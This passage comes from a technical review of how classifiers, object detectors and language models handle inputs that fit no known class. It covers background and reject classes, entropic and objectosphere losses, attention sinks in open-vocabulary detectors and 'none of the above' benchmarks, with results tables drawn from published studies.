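$$J_R(x) = J_E(x) + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \lVert F(x) \rVert,\, 0)^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is a known example} \\ \lVert F(x) \rVert^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is a background example} \end{cases}$$

Here $\lVert F(x) \rVert$ is the length of the feature vector, $\xi$ is the minimum length for known examples, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. If $\xi$ is 50, a known example of length 30 adds $400\lambda$ to the loss and one of length 60 adds nothing. A background example of length 3 adds $9\lambda$.

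Dhamija and colleagues trained one set of networks on handwritten digits, with handwritten letters as background. They trained another set on the ten object classes of the CIFAR-10 collection, with half the categories of the related CIFAR-100 collection as background. The table shows the share of familiar images that each method classified correctly at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Known classes | Unfamiliar test images | Softmax threshold | Background class | Entropic open-set loss | Objectosphere loss |
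|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Devanagari characters | 8% | 75% | 96% | 97% |
| Digits | Letters in varied typefaces | 50% | 91% | 95% | 96% |
| Digits | Photographs of objects | 93% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Objects | House numbers | 46% | 48% | 43% | 51% |
| Objects | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 36% |

The background class beat the plain threshold in every row. The new losses did substantially better than the background class on Devanagari characters, but the differences were much smaller on object photographs. On house numbers, the entropic loss did worse than the plain threshold. Multiplying the top share by the length of the feature vector raised the objectosphere results in the last two rows to 55% and 43%.

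Digit networks trained with letters as background could also reject photographs, but training with photographs as background did not help them reject letters. Photographs are so different from digits that a network can learn to reject them without learning to tell digits from similar shapes.

### Known unknowns and new ones

A background class is trained on kinds of input that its designers thought of, often called known unknowns. Kinds that appear only after training are a harder test. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues tested the two separately, using three combinations of known, background and new classes from ImageNet photographs. In the first, the known classes were breeds of dog, the background was other four-legged animals, and the new kinds were dissimilar things such as vehicles and food. In the second, the known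 classes and the background were different breeds of hunting dog, and the new kinds were other four-legged animals. The third mixed many categories, with the known, background and new classes all similar to one another.

The next table shows the fraction of familiar images classified correctly at a false-alarm rate of 10%, with a threshold on the largest share assigned to any known class. "Seen" means new photographs of the background classes.

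| Known classes | Unfamiliar test images | No background data | Background class | Entropic open-set loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Seen: four-legged animals | 44% | 62% | 68% |
| Dogs | New: vehicles, food, devices | 55% | 55% | 67% |
| Hunting dogs | Seen: other hunting dogs | 34% | 47% | 61% |
| Hunting dogs | New: other four-legged animals | 44% | 40% | 48% |
| Mixed | Seen: similar classes | 43% | 56% | 66% |
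| Mixed | New: similar classes | 54% | 55% | 57% |

The background class added 13 to 18 percentage points for kinds of input seen in training, but for new kinds its effect ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 1. Testing a null class only on held-out examples of the same background would therefore show a large improvement, most of which would disappear on new kinds. The entropic loss generalized better. It added 12 points for vehicles and food, but only 3 or 4 for new kinds that resembled the known classes.

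The background class did slightly better at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only for dogs against distant things, where it raised the share of dogs named correctly from 32% to 37%. For hunting dogs against other animals, it lowered the share from 19% to 15%. The results for OpenMax also depended on how distant the unfamiliar inputs were. Added to a network with the entropic loss, OpenMax raised the share of dogs named correctly against distant things from 17% to 36% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It brought no real improvement in the mixed set.

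Later work has run into the same limit. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) measures uncertainty by slightly changing the network's parameters, and reports that the measure can fail when unknown inputs closely resemble known classes. It attributes these failures to real overlap between the classes and adds a second detection stage to handle them. Overlap is also an obstacle in the learnability results.

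### The dispute over an explicit reject class

Vernekar and colleagues recommended an explicit reject class in 2019 because, in their two-cluster experiment, it rejected distant points that the confidence loss did not. They also cited contrary evidence from Lee and colleagues (2018), who found a reject class worse than the confidence loss on images, and from Hendrycks and colleagues (2019), whose experiments also favored the confidence loss.

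Vernekar and colleagues suggested that Lee's background examples were at fault. Lee's team had used a generative network to produce images near the edge of the known data. Vernekar and colleagues trained such a generator on their two clusters, and even after much tuning it covered only part of the boundary. This makes their explanation plausible, but a failure on points in a plane doesn't establish what went wrong with Lee's images. Hendrycks's background examples came from a large natural collection, and for those the theory gave no reason to prefer either method.

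In the ImageNet comparison, the reject class performed worse than the entropic loss in almost every case. However, Bisgin and colleagues reduced the weight of background examples when training the reject class, to balance the classes, and left them at full weight for the entropic loss. This difference may explain some of the gap.

I think the most useful evidence is a CIFAR-100 comparison by Bitterwolf and colleagues, because it shows how much the results depend on which output the designer thresholds.

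The score is the chance that the system rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Method and output | House numbers (far) | CIFAR-10 objects (near) | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background class, null output | 97% | 61% | 88% |
| Background class, top known-class probability | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| Confidence loss, top class probability | 90% | 76% | 90% |

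The top two rows describe the same networks. Their null output worked very well on far images but poorly on near ones, while their top known-class probability matched the confidence loss almost exactly. Much of the dispute may therefore concern which number to threshold and which background examples to use, more than whether the network has an extra class.

Another part of the case against the reject class has weakened. Dhamija and colleagues observed that unknown inputs naturally produce short feature vectors, with an average length of 32 against 95 for known digits, and designed the objectosphere loss to increase the difference. Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (2024), found the opposite in large modern networks trained on ImageNet. In one class they illustrate, the average length was 3.5 for real members and 5.3 to 5.9 for unfamiliar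 images that the network had wrongly assigned to the class. Their method, PostMax, divides the top raw score by the length of the feature vector, whereas the scaled objectosphere method multiplies by it.

This doesn't refute the objectosphere loss, because training can impose short vectors even if the network wouldn't produce them by default. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025) did roughly this in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They found the parts of each training photograph that the network didn't associate with the labeled object, such as branches behind a bird, and trained the network to shrink their features. The features of unfamiliar photographs also shrank, and detection improved. The unfamiliar images came from separate collections of textures, scenes and house numbers, so the result provides little evidence about near classes.

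Some recent designs use background examples without giving them a class. *SCOPE* (2026) monitors readbacks, in which pilots repeat an air traffic controller's instructions. It gives each known type of readback its own probability and uses unknown examples only to tighten the boundaries, on the grounds that unknown communication patterns are too open-ended for a single class to represent. It then rejects any message too far from stored examples of the known types.

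### How much a better classifier helps

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, asked whether classifiers need special methods to recognize inputs from unknown classes. Across standard image benchmarks and three training methods, they found a correlation of 0.95 between a network's accuracy on known classes and its ability to separate known from unknown ones. On ImageNet, with many different network designs, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. They attribute this to more accurate networks tending to be better calibrated, which makes low confidence a better sign of an unknown class.

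They then improved an ordinary classifier with longer training and more varied images, and applied the threshold to its highest raw score instead of its highest softmax probability, which loses the scores' absolute level. This simple system set new records on four of six benchmarks, and the best specialized method had almost no advantage over it after similar improvements.

Vaze and colleagues measured how well methods separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs by averaging over all possible thresholds. Their results call for caution because this average can hide poor performance at the strict thresholds a monitor needs. In Bisgin's test of dogs against things very unlike dogs, the method that uses an ordinary network's highest raw score reached 97% on this measure, and OpenMax reached 92%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, however, the raw-score method classified only 14% of dogs correctly, and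 OpenMax classified 28%.

The other problem is choosing the threshold. In many experiments, researchers set it using the same unknown images on which they report results, which nobody can do in deployment. Cruz and colleagues argue that a fair test should set the threshold on one collection of unknowns and measure accuracy on another.

### One null class or several

If unknown inputs have little in common, forcing them into one class may be the mistake. Koch, Riess and Köhler, in *LORD* (2023), compared three ways of using background examples across six types of classifier:

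- **Single label:** all background examples form one null class.
- **Multiple labels:** each background example becomes its own class, and a match with any of them counts as "unknown".
- **Known versus rest:** background examples get no class and serve only as counterexamples to the known ones. For neural networks, this meant the entropic open-set loss.

Using background data raised the share of familiar images named correctly by up to 30 percentage points when the test included the background classes. The gains were generally smaller when the test contained only new kinds, and some classifiers did worse than with no background data. Known versus rest was the most dependable strategy, and the neural network that used it beat its baseline in both kinds of test.

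The single label failed badly for a neural network on a face-recognition task with 610 known people and 1,070 background people. The training set held three photographs of each known person and one of each background person. The null class was therefore hundreds of times larger than any named class, and the network mostly output "unknown". This is an extreme case of the class-share effect described in the theory section.

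Koch and colleagues also made artificial background examples by blending the features of two known classes. For several classifiers, these worked about as well as real background data, and sometimes better. However, a point halfway between two classes can fall inside a third, and the classifier then learns to reject examples of that third class. Discarding blends too close to any class's average fixed this for a nearest-neighbor classifier but could worsen a neural network's performance.

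Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) ran a more realistic test in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, using 14,427 cases of skin disease. The 26 most common conditions accounted for about 80% of cases in the source data, and hundreds of rarer conditions made up the rest. Each rare condition had too few examples to form a reliable class of its own, but a system that ignored them all would be wrong about a large share of patients.

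Roy and colleagues gave the network a separate abstention class for each rare condition in the training set. The network simultaneously learned to tell individual conditions apart and to separate common conditions from rare ones as a group. Probability on any of the rare classes counts towards handing the case to a doctor, so the network can be useful without naming the rare condition correctly. This approach outperformed leading alternatives that also trained on rare cases, including a single abstention class.

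Roy and colleagues divided the 199 rare conditions so that none appeared in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets. Every rare condition in the test set was therefore new to the network. Real patients would include some with rare conditions from the training set, so Roy and colleagues note that their results may understate performance in practice. However, the unseen conditions were all skin diseases photographed in similar settings, and they probably resembled the training conditions more than new attacks on a guard model resemble the attacks it was trained on.

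### Who gets the remaining errors

An average can also hide which groups have the most errors after a classifier rejects uncertain inputs. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied classifiers that answer only when their confidence passes a threshold. It used five datasets on which networks are known to rely on misleading cues. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lung from an X-ray. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

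Raising the threshold increased average accuracy on all five collections. For the group with the lowest accuracy, the results were much worse:

- On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to identify hair color, accuracy for this group fell as the network abstained more.
- On the chest X-rays, a collection of bird photographs and a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
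- On pairs of sentences, where the task was to judge whether one followed from the other, it rose from 65% to 75% when the network answered only half the questions. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.

An invented example shows how abstention can lower accuracy. Suppose the network classifies 100 patients with fluid but no tube and gets 50 right. Its confidence is above the threshold for 20 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones. Abstaining on the rest removes 30 right answers and only 10 wrong ones. The network then gets 20 of the remaining 60 cases right, so its accuracy falls from 50% to 33%.

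Jones and colleagues found that a training method designed to equalize accuracy across groups largely fixed the problem, and abstention then helped every group. But the method requires group labels during training, and a team building a safety monitor may not know in advance which kinds of harm its classifier will confidently mistake for ordinary use.

### Malware that changes over time

Malware authors change their programs to avoid detection, so malware classifiers keep receiving unfamiliar inputs. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) improves Transcend, a system that quarantines doubtful programs for later analysis. After the classifier labels a program, the system uses ideas from conformal prediction to check how unusual the program is compared with past examples with that label. For example, if the classifier labels an app harmless but only 12 of 1,000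 known harmless apps are at least as unusual, the app scores 1.2%. The system quarantines the app if that score is below the threshold for harmless apps.

Barbero and colleagues tested their version on data from 2014 to 2019, removing sources of bias in the earlier evaluation. It outperformed existing rejection methods and needed much less computation than the original. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) still uses Transcend as a direct comparison for a newer detector.

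Quarantine suits this problem because a rejected program goes to an analyst, whose label can help update the classifier. But it takes analysts' time and only catches programs whose measured features are unusual. Barbero and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a new malware family has the same measured features as harmless apps. Neither the classifier nor the check would distinguish such a program from a harmless app, so it would not be quarantined.

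## Experiments on object detectors

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels each one. An image classifier assigns one label per image, but a detector often classifies about a thousand candidate regions, most commonly as background. An unfamiliar object can cause two kinds of error. The detector may label it as a known class, which is a false alarm, or as background, which leaves it out of the output.

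### How a detector scores a region

Detectors differ in how they represent the null category. Faster R-CNN, which many of these experiments use, works in two stages. The first stage gives each region an objectness score, which estimates how likely it is to contain any kind of object, and passes on the top-ranked regions. The second stage applies softmax to the named classes plus a background class, which is trained on regions with no labeled object. Early detectors in the YOLO family combine an objectness score with a separate yes/no score for each class. RetinaNet uses only the yes/no scores, so a region counts as background when no class scores high enough.

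In Faster R-CNN, the background class can lower the other classes' scores, but the detector can still report a named class when background scores highest. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, explain that such detectors evaluate each named class's probability separately and don't check whether background scored higher. The detectors skip this check because background can score higher than the correct class even on known objects. If a region gets 50% for background, 40% for car and 10% for truck, the detector will report a car at any threshold below 40%.

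Most of these experiments measure accuracy by average precision (AP). A box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a labeled box closely enough. For AP50, the shared area must be at least half of the total area that the two boxes cover. Researchers lower the confidence threshold step by step and average the precision over the levels of recall reached. They then usually average the results over classes. Incorrect boxes reduce AP only if they have higher confidence than some correct ones.

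### Unknown objects with known names

Dhamija and colleagues took detectors trained on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection, and tested them on objects from other classes. Training should have taught the detectors to reject everything outside the 20 classes, but they often labeled unknown objects as known ones with high confidence. In pictures of objects such as elephants, clocks and scissors, Faster R-CNN reported a cow with 96% confidence and a horse with 93%, and RetinaNet reported a cow with 77%.

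They give the same explanation that Bendale and Boult gave for the limits of an "other" class in classifiers, which is that no background set covers every kind of object. A background class or separate yes/no scores help reject some unknown objects, but neither bounds open-space risk. YOLO's objectness score had a related weakness. Its designers described it as the probability that a region contains a *known* object, but it was also high for many unknown ones.

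Newer detectors still make these errors. In *From COCO to COCO-FP*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) started with the 5,000-image test set of COCO, a collection with 80 labeled classes, and added 3,772 photographs that contained no objects from those classes. Any box a detector drew on the added photographs was therefore a false alarm. The AP50 of YOLOv9-E, a strong recent detector, fell from 72.8 to 65.7.

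Liu and colleagues deliberately added difficult photographs, keeping only those in which another detector, Co-DETR, had reported something with a confidence above 0.3, so the drop doesn't show how often detectors fail on ordinary empty scenes. Every conventional detector in the comparison lost between 2.8 and 7.8 points, which shows that different designs make similar mistakes. When Liu and colleagues limited the boxes on the added photographs to scores of at most 0.3, YOLOv9-E's AP rose from 50.2 to 54.5, close to its 55.6 on the original images. Most of the drop therefore came from confident errors, and a higher rejection threshold wouldn't have helped much.

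### The missing option in text-prompted detectors

Open-vocabulary detectors take class names as text, so a user can type "tractor" and get boxes around tractors without training the detector on that class. *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors* (Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf, 2026) found that when a user names something that isn't in the picture, many of these detectors report it anyway. One confidently labeled a golden retriever as a tractor.

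Ruis and colleagues measured the problem on LVIS, an image dataset with 1,203 classes. For each image, LVIS lists some classes confirmed to be absent. If the prompt names only one of these classes, every box the detector draws is a false alarm. One version of the LLMDet detector produced 2.4 false boxes per prompt at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

The problem depends on how a detector combines text and image. Late-interaction detectors process the two separately and compare the results at the end. They made some false alarms on images without the target, but no more than ordinary detectors. Early-fusion detectors mix text information into the image features during processing, and all of those in the study did much worse.

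The mixing uses attention, which gives each image patch a set of weights over the words in the prompt and adds information from the words in those proportions. The weights come from a softmax, so they always sum to one. If "tractor" is the only word, every patch must take in tractor information, even those that show a dog. Ruis and colleagues suspect that a later stage sets its confidence by comparing how much information from each class is present, which would favor "tractor" when it is the only class.

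The pattern of false alarms supports this account. False alarms were as common for everyday classes as for rare ones, at about 2.3 per image, but tended to increase with the number of medium-sized and large objects in the image. The detectors seem to find real objects and then assign them whatever label is available.

To see how different prompts affect a patch that shows a dog, suppose its raw attention scores are −2 for "tractor", −2.2 for "parakeet", 4 for "dog" and 1.5 for a neutral token with no particular meaning.

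| Prompt | Tractor | Parakeet | Dog | Neutral token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor | 100% | – | – | – |
| Tractor, parakeet | 55% | 45% | – | – |
| Tractor, parakeet, neutral token | 3% | 2% | – | 95% |
| Tractor, dog, neutral token | 0% | – | 92% | 8% |

Adding another wrong class name only divides the weight between two absent classes, and one of them still scores highest. Ruis and colleagues found that this doesn't reduce false alarms on images without a target. Adding the name of something that *is* in the picture, such as the grass around the dog, usually removes the error, but the user has to know what the picture contains.

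Even correct category names don't always improve detection. Liu and colleagues gave open-vocabulary detectors the names of all 50 categories in the added photographs. AP50 rose only from 57.4 to 58.1 for a version of YOLO-World not trained on COCO, and fell from 71.0 to 66.9 for Grounding DINO-B. Grounding DINO-B also lost 4.7 points on the original COCO images, so the longer prompt itself may have lowered its scores. Ruis and colleagues note that the predictions of early-fusion detectors vary a lot with the number and order of classes in the prompt.

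Training didn't prevent the problem because every training image contained at least one class from its prompt. Training therefore only required the information about absent classes to be weaker than the information about present ones. When an image contains none of the classes in its prompt, the network has only the weaker information to use.

The remedy was to add neutral tokens, called attention sinks, to the prompt and treat them as additional classes. The system discards any box that the detector assigns to a sink. The method needs no retraining. The sinks can be random vectors, the average of all the word vectors in the model's vocabulary, or a string of brackets. No choice worked best for every detector, but a trial on 64 images was enough to pick a good one. Ruis and colleagues also tried training the sinks, including a version that marked them as background, but trained sinks worked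 no better than untrained ones.

For the main comparison, they raised each detector's threshold until it averaged one false positive per 20 background images, then calculated AP from the remaining boxes. Ordinary AP does not count false positives on images without the target.

| Detector | AP at 0.05 false positives, without sinks | With sinks | Ordinary AP, without sinks | With sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
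| LLMDet Swin-T | 0.140 | 0.326 | 0.464 | 0.448 |
| LLMDet Swin-B | 0.125 | 0.349 | 0.466 | 0.499 |
| MM-Grounding DINO | 0.148 | 0.306 | 0.407 | 0.426 |
| GLIP | 0.180 | 0.229 | 0.333 | 0.302 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.098 | 0.152 | 0.396 | 0.359 |

The sinks more than doubled AP at the strict threshold for the first three detectors. Ordinary AP fell by 0.031 for GLIP and 0.037 for Grounding DINO, largely because some correct boxes that already had low confidence fell below the threshold. In one street scene, for example, LLMDet Swin-T no longer detected one of the bicycles. Ordinary AP can fall further. On POPE, a second benchmark, it fell from 0.590 to 0.519 for LLMDet Swin-T.

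Some designs don't have the weakness that sinks repair. OV-DINO, a late-interaction detector, scored 0.316 at the same strict threshold without sinks. Ruis and colleagues still see reasons to use early fusion, which can handle more complex requests, such as finding an object from a description.

The alternative, training on more absent classes, generalized poorly. Grounding DINO had been trained on COCO, and it kept about three-quarters of its ordinary AP at the strict threshold when given COCO's class names. It kept only a quarter when given LVIS class names on images from the same collection. Its developers trained later versions on many more absent classes, but one still labeled a red panda as Jenga blocks.

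Most of the false alarms that remained with sinks involved similar classes, such as a Labrador labeled as a cocker spaniel. A neutral token can absorb attention from an irrelevant patch, but a Labrador patch actually resembles "cocker spaniel".

### Near misses as background

Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, tried to fix this kind of error through training. They asked a language model for categories that resemble the known classes without belonging to them, and collected about 2,000 photographs of such objects. They then trained existing detectors for another 20 rounds on the original data plus these photographs, treating all the lookalike objects as background.

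The test used 1,000 images of objects similar to the known classes and 1,000 images of very different objects or empty scenes. None contained a known object, so every detection was an error. Some versions of the detectors also had a filter that compares each detected object with stored training examples and discards it if even the nearest ones are too different. The table shows the number of false detections by YOLOv10 models trained on BDD-100K, a set of driving scenes, and on PASCAL VOC.

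| Known classes | Test images | Original | Original with filter | Trained on near misses | Trained on near misses, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-100K | Near | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
| BDD-100K | Far | 666 | 371 | 85 | 47 |
| PASCAL VOC | Near | 946 | 443 | 326 | 134 |
| PASCAL VOC | Far | 440 | 174 | 131 | 60 |

On the driving task, near-miss training cut false detections on near images by 81%, and adding the filter brought the reduction to 89%. The training lowered mean AP by about one percentage point, from about 26%. That drop doesn't include the filter's effect. Wu and colleagues set the filter's threshold so that it also discards about 5% of the detections on images of known classes.

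Detectors trained on near misses also learned to reject far objects, just as digit classifiers trained on letters had learned to reject photographs. A smaller experiment selected near misses by how similar their names were to those of the known classes. Training on the closest categories gave fewer false detections on near images than training on the most distant (143 versus 226), but also a lower mean AP (24.6% versus 25.2%).

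A team that finds a specific error after deployment can use the same method on a small scale. Detectors trained on driving scenes often labeled horses as pedestrians. Training on 64 pictures of horses removed more than 60% of the false detections on other horse pictures, and training on 200 removed more than 80%.

The errors that remained after both training and the filter had several causes. Some objects closely resembled members of a known class, such as a white tiger cub that the detector labeled a cat. In other cases the surroundings seem to have influenced the label most, as with a monkey on green grass that was labeled a bird. The detector also labeled a clothed bear sculpture a person, presumably because of its shape.

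### Letting background overrule a detection

In a separate test, Wu and colleagues modified Faster R-CNN to discard a detection if background had the highest probability of any class for that region, which the detector does not normally do. They made no other change to it.

| Known classes | Background can veto | Precision | Recall | Mean AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-100K | No | 0.613 | 0.716 | 0.264 |
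| BDD-100K | Yes | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.252 |
| PASCAL VOC | No | 0.544 | 0.697 | 0.402 |
| PASCAL VOC | Yes | 0.695 | 0.646 | 0.391 |

The BDD-100K figures imply that the veto removed about 252 false detections and 77 correct ones for every 1,000 labeled objects. Mean AP fell by only about one percentage point, so it barely reflects the loss of correct detections.

Wu and colleagues examined the boxes that the veto discarded. Most were near the edge of the image, contained small or partly hidden objects, or came from scenes with difficult lighting. One contained a distant, partly hidden car. They report that most of the discarded boxes were false positives and that few true detections were lost, but the drop in recall means the veto removed about one in nine of the objects the detector had previously found. These losses fit the second hypothesis, that a null category takes real cases where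 the evidence is weak. The veto also removed more than half of the false detections, as the first hypothesis would predict.

By these figures, the veto is worth using if a missed object is less than about 3.3 times as bad as a false detection. A distant car that the detector misses in one video frame may be easy to find a second later, but the experiment didn't include video.

### Objects that a detector learns to ignore

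Both of Wu's changes make a detector report fewer objects. A driving detector that labels a horse as a pedestrian at least marks an obstacle. If it treats the horse as background instead, the count of false alarms falls, but the rest of the system gets no sign that anything is in the road.

Ordinary training can have the same effect without any deliberate near misses. Annotators label only the classes on their list, and training treats most of the remaining image as background. A street photograph may contain an unlabeled suitcase or dog, and the detector learns to give such objects low scores. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that many methods for detecting unfamiliar objects can't correct this. These methods judge the boxes that a detector has already produced, so they never examine an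 object without a box.

Liang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection*, changed how the detector learns what an object is. Their objectness score learns only from boxes that overlap a labeled object:

- A box that fits the object closely has a target score of 1.
- A box that covers only part of the object, or extends far beyond it, has to stay below a fixed ceiling.
- A box elsewhere in the image has no target, because it might contain an unlabeled object.

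Unknown objects tend to have features similar to those of known ones, so they also get high scores. A separate loss keeps scores low for real background by reducing the scores of only the boxes that already look least like objects.

Another approach is to look for unlabeled objects in the training images and give them their own class. In *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection*, Fontanel, Tarantino and colleagues (2022) first trained the objectness stage of Faster R-CNN. They then took regions with high objectness and little or no overlap with any labeled object, and used them to train an extra "unknown" class.

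The finished detector found only 5.2% of the unknown objects in the test images, compared with 2.5% for a standard detector with a threshold on its top probability. The idea had seemed promising because objectness averaged 0.98 for known objects and 0.97 for unknown ones. Those averages cover only regions already matched to an object, so they leave out objects the first stage failed to propose. They also don't measure what the second stage does with a region after it receives a high objectness score.

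Ilyas and colleagues created the missing examples rather than searching for them, using an image generator to add unusual objects, such as animals and household items, to street scenes. They then trained detectors to find these objects and assign them to an extra class. This class is a catch-all category as this report uses the term, and the detector can still treat empty road as background. The next table compares these detectors, on real objects, with one trained only on the known classes. For that detector, any box on an unfamiliar object counted as a success, whatever its label.

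| Test set | Known classes only: share of unfamiliar objects found | False boxes | With catch-all category: share found | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 25.5% | 144 | 85.2% | 471 |
| LostAndFound | 28.7% | 3,932 | 64.6% | 2,565 |
| RoadAnomaly | 60.9% | 6,772 | 57.3% | 1,222 |

With the catch-all category, the detector found 332 more objects on RoadObstacle but also produced 327 more false boxes. On LostAndFound, it found more objects and produced fewer false boxes. RoadAnomaly consists of pictures from the web, often with dense groups such as flocks of sheep. On that dataset, the detector found slightly fewer objects with the catch-all category but produced far fewer false boxes.

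Accuracy on the known classes fell by about two points. AP fell by 1.2 points for cars and 0.9 for pedestrians, but by 3.5 for bicycles and 3.2 for trailers. Part of the loss came from painting over labeled objects, which left fewer examples of classes that were already rare. AP for buses, which were also rare but were never painted over, fell by only 0.7 points. Using a quarter of the artificial objects kept most of the benefit and reduced the loss on the known classes to 0.4 points.

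Ilyas and colleagues also had to keep known objects out of the catch-all category. When they asked the image generator to replace a car with something unusual, it sometimes drew another car, which would then have been labeled "unfamiliar object". A second detector found 1,307 such cars. Restoring the original images and labels raised AP for cars from 51.0 to 54.7.

The two training methods label similar material in opposite ways. Wu and colleagues train a detector to treat objects that resemble a known class as background, while Ilyas and colleagues train theirs to draw a box around objects outside the list. Background seems the right label for a fire alarm, which can safely ignore most things other than fire, but for a car, anything solid in the road matters.

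However, reporting every unknown object isn't a well-defined task. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, ask whether a car's tires, mirrors and headlights count as objects. The task doesn't specify which of these a detector should report, so researchers can't score it fairly. Hosoya and colleagues propose limiting the task to unknown members of a broader known group, such as new animal species or unfamiliar traffic signs. Even on this narrower task, three specialized methods did no better overall than an ordinary detector that used its class scores to flag uncertain boxes.

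### Flaws in the tests

Standard benchmarks rarely test whether a detector can report nothing. Nearly every image in COCO and LVIS contains at least one labeled object, and common training software often removes the images that don't. Ruis and colleagues contrast these datasets with security cameras and medical imaging, where images without the target far outnumber those with it. A detector can therefore score well on these benchmarks and still produce frequent false alarms in use.

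Tests with unknown objects often measure only one kind of error. One popular metric, as several studies used it, compares the number of unknown objects reported as known with the total number of detections in known classes. Fontanel and colleagues note that a detector could score perfectly by treating every unknown object as background. Hosoya and colleagues add that this metric and a related one evaluate a detector at a single threshold, and that the ranking of methods changes with the threshold.

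The "unknown" test images may also contain known objects. Wu and colleagues ran another detector, trained on more than 500 categories, on a widely used set of 1,852 images that should have had none, and found known objects in 104 of them. These objects made up 12.75% of all detections by the PASCAL VOC model and 13.77% of those by the BDD-100K model. The benchmark counted correct detections of known objects, such as a car, as false alarms, which raised the measured false-alarm rate by 9.9 percentage points for PASCAL VOC and 5.6 for BDD-100K.

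The opposite mistake, leaving unknown objects in the images of known classes, affects the filter's threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold so that the filter accepts 95% of detections on these images. But about 17% of the BDD-100K images and 9% of the PASCAL VOC images contained unknown objects. If the detector labels a camel as a horse and the filter correctly rejects it, the benchmark counts the rejection as a lost known object. Researchers must then loosen the filter to reach 95%, so it lets through more unknown objects in the main test.

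Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, found overlaps in the same benchmark. Some pictures included unlabeled people, and in others annotators had labeled the food and cutlery on a dining table but not the table itself. They also found a larger gap, which was that a Faster R-CNN trained on driving scenes reported nothing in 59% of the images in one "unknown" set. The usual metrics score only the boxes a detector produces, so these images had no effect on the results. A detector that missed even more objects could have scored the same or better.

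Montoya and colleagues removed the overlaps by hand, sorted the unknown objects by their similarity to the known classes and counted the ones that detectors ignored. On average, the methods correctly identified about 14% of the near objects. For the most distant objects, methods based on output scores identified about 3%, and methods that used the network's internal features identified about 9%. Detectors more often mistook near objects for known classes and more often ignored distant ones. Distant inputs are usually easier to reject in image classification, but a detector has to find an object before it can flag it as unfamiliar.

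## Experiments on language models offered "none of the above"

A language model can work as a classifier without training for the task. A developer lists the labels in a prompt and asks for the one that fits, so adding a null category takes only a few words. But unlike a background class, this null category has no training examples, so the model has to infer that no label fits.

Researchers mostly use two kinds of multiple-choice test to study how language models handle "none of the above". The removal test deletes the correct answer, which makes "none of the above" correct. If a model picks one of the remaining answers, its error is equivalent to a false alarm. The addition test keeps the correct answer and adds "none of the above" as a wrong option. A model that picks it has declined needlessly, which in a monitor would be a miss. A model that always answered "none" would get a perfect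 score on the removal test, so the results of either test are hard to interpret without the other.

### KNOW-NO

*LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) introduced KNOW-NO, a benchmark built around the removal test. It has three tasks. In the first, the model sorts 1,000 messages from bank customers into 77 intents, such as "lost or stolen card". The others are 1,000 questions about children's stories and 1,049 passages from research papers, each with a missing equation that the model must choose from four candidates. The removal test used three prompt designs:

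- "None-of-them" appeared in the list of options.
- The instructions told the model to return "none-of-them" if no option was correct.
- The prompt gave no hint. The model could pass by objecting to the options or by supplying the right answer itself.

GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, got these scores:

| Task | Right answer listed | Removed, "none" as an option | Removed, "none" in the instructions | Removed, no hint |
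|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | 99% | 80% | 80% | 41% |
| Bank messages | 69% | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Equations | 45% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

Four people who answered a sample of the story questions scored 100%, 96%, 97% and 93% in the same four conditions.

The bank task most resembles a working classifier, because every message shares one fixed list of labels. GPT-4o also did worst on this task relative to its ordinary accuracy. Some of these errors may be more defensible than the 2% figure suggests, since with 77 intents a neighboring label can nearly fit. GPT-4o also chose a wrong label for 31% of the messages when the right one was available, so for those messages the removal test reveals little about whether it can notice a missing label.

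Llama 3 8B, a small model, scored 30% on the original equation questions and 39% when "none-of-them" was the correct option. In the addition test, where "none-of-them" replaced a wrong option, its accuracy fell to 15%. This suggests that it often chose "none" whether or not the right equation was there. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus lost no accuracy in that test.

### Twenty-eight models, and people

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran both tests on 28 models with questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They left out questions where removing the right answer would make another option defensible. For example, "embryo" becomes a reasonable answer to a question about stages of development if "fetus" is removed.

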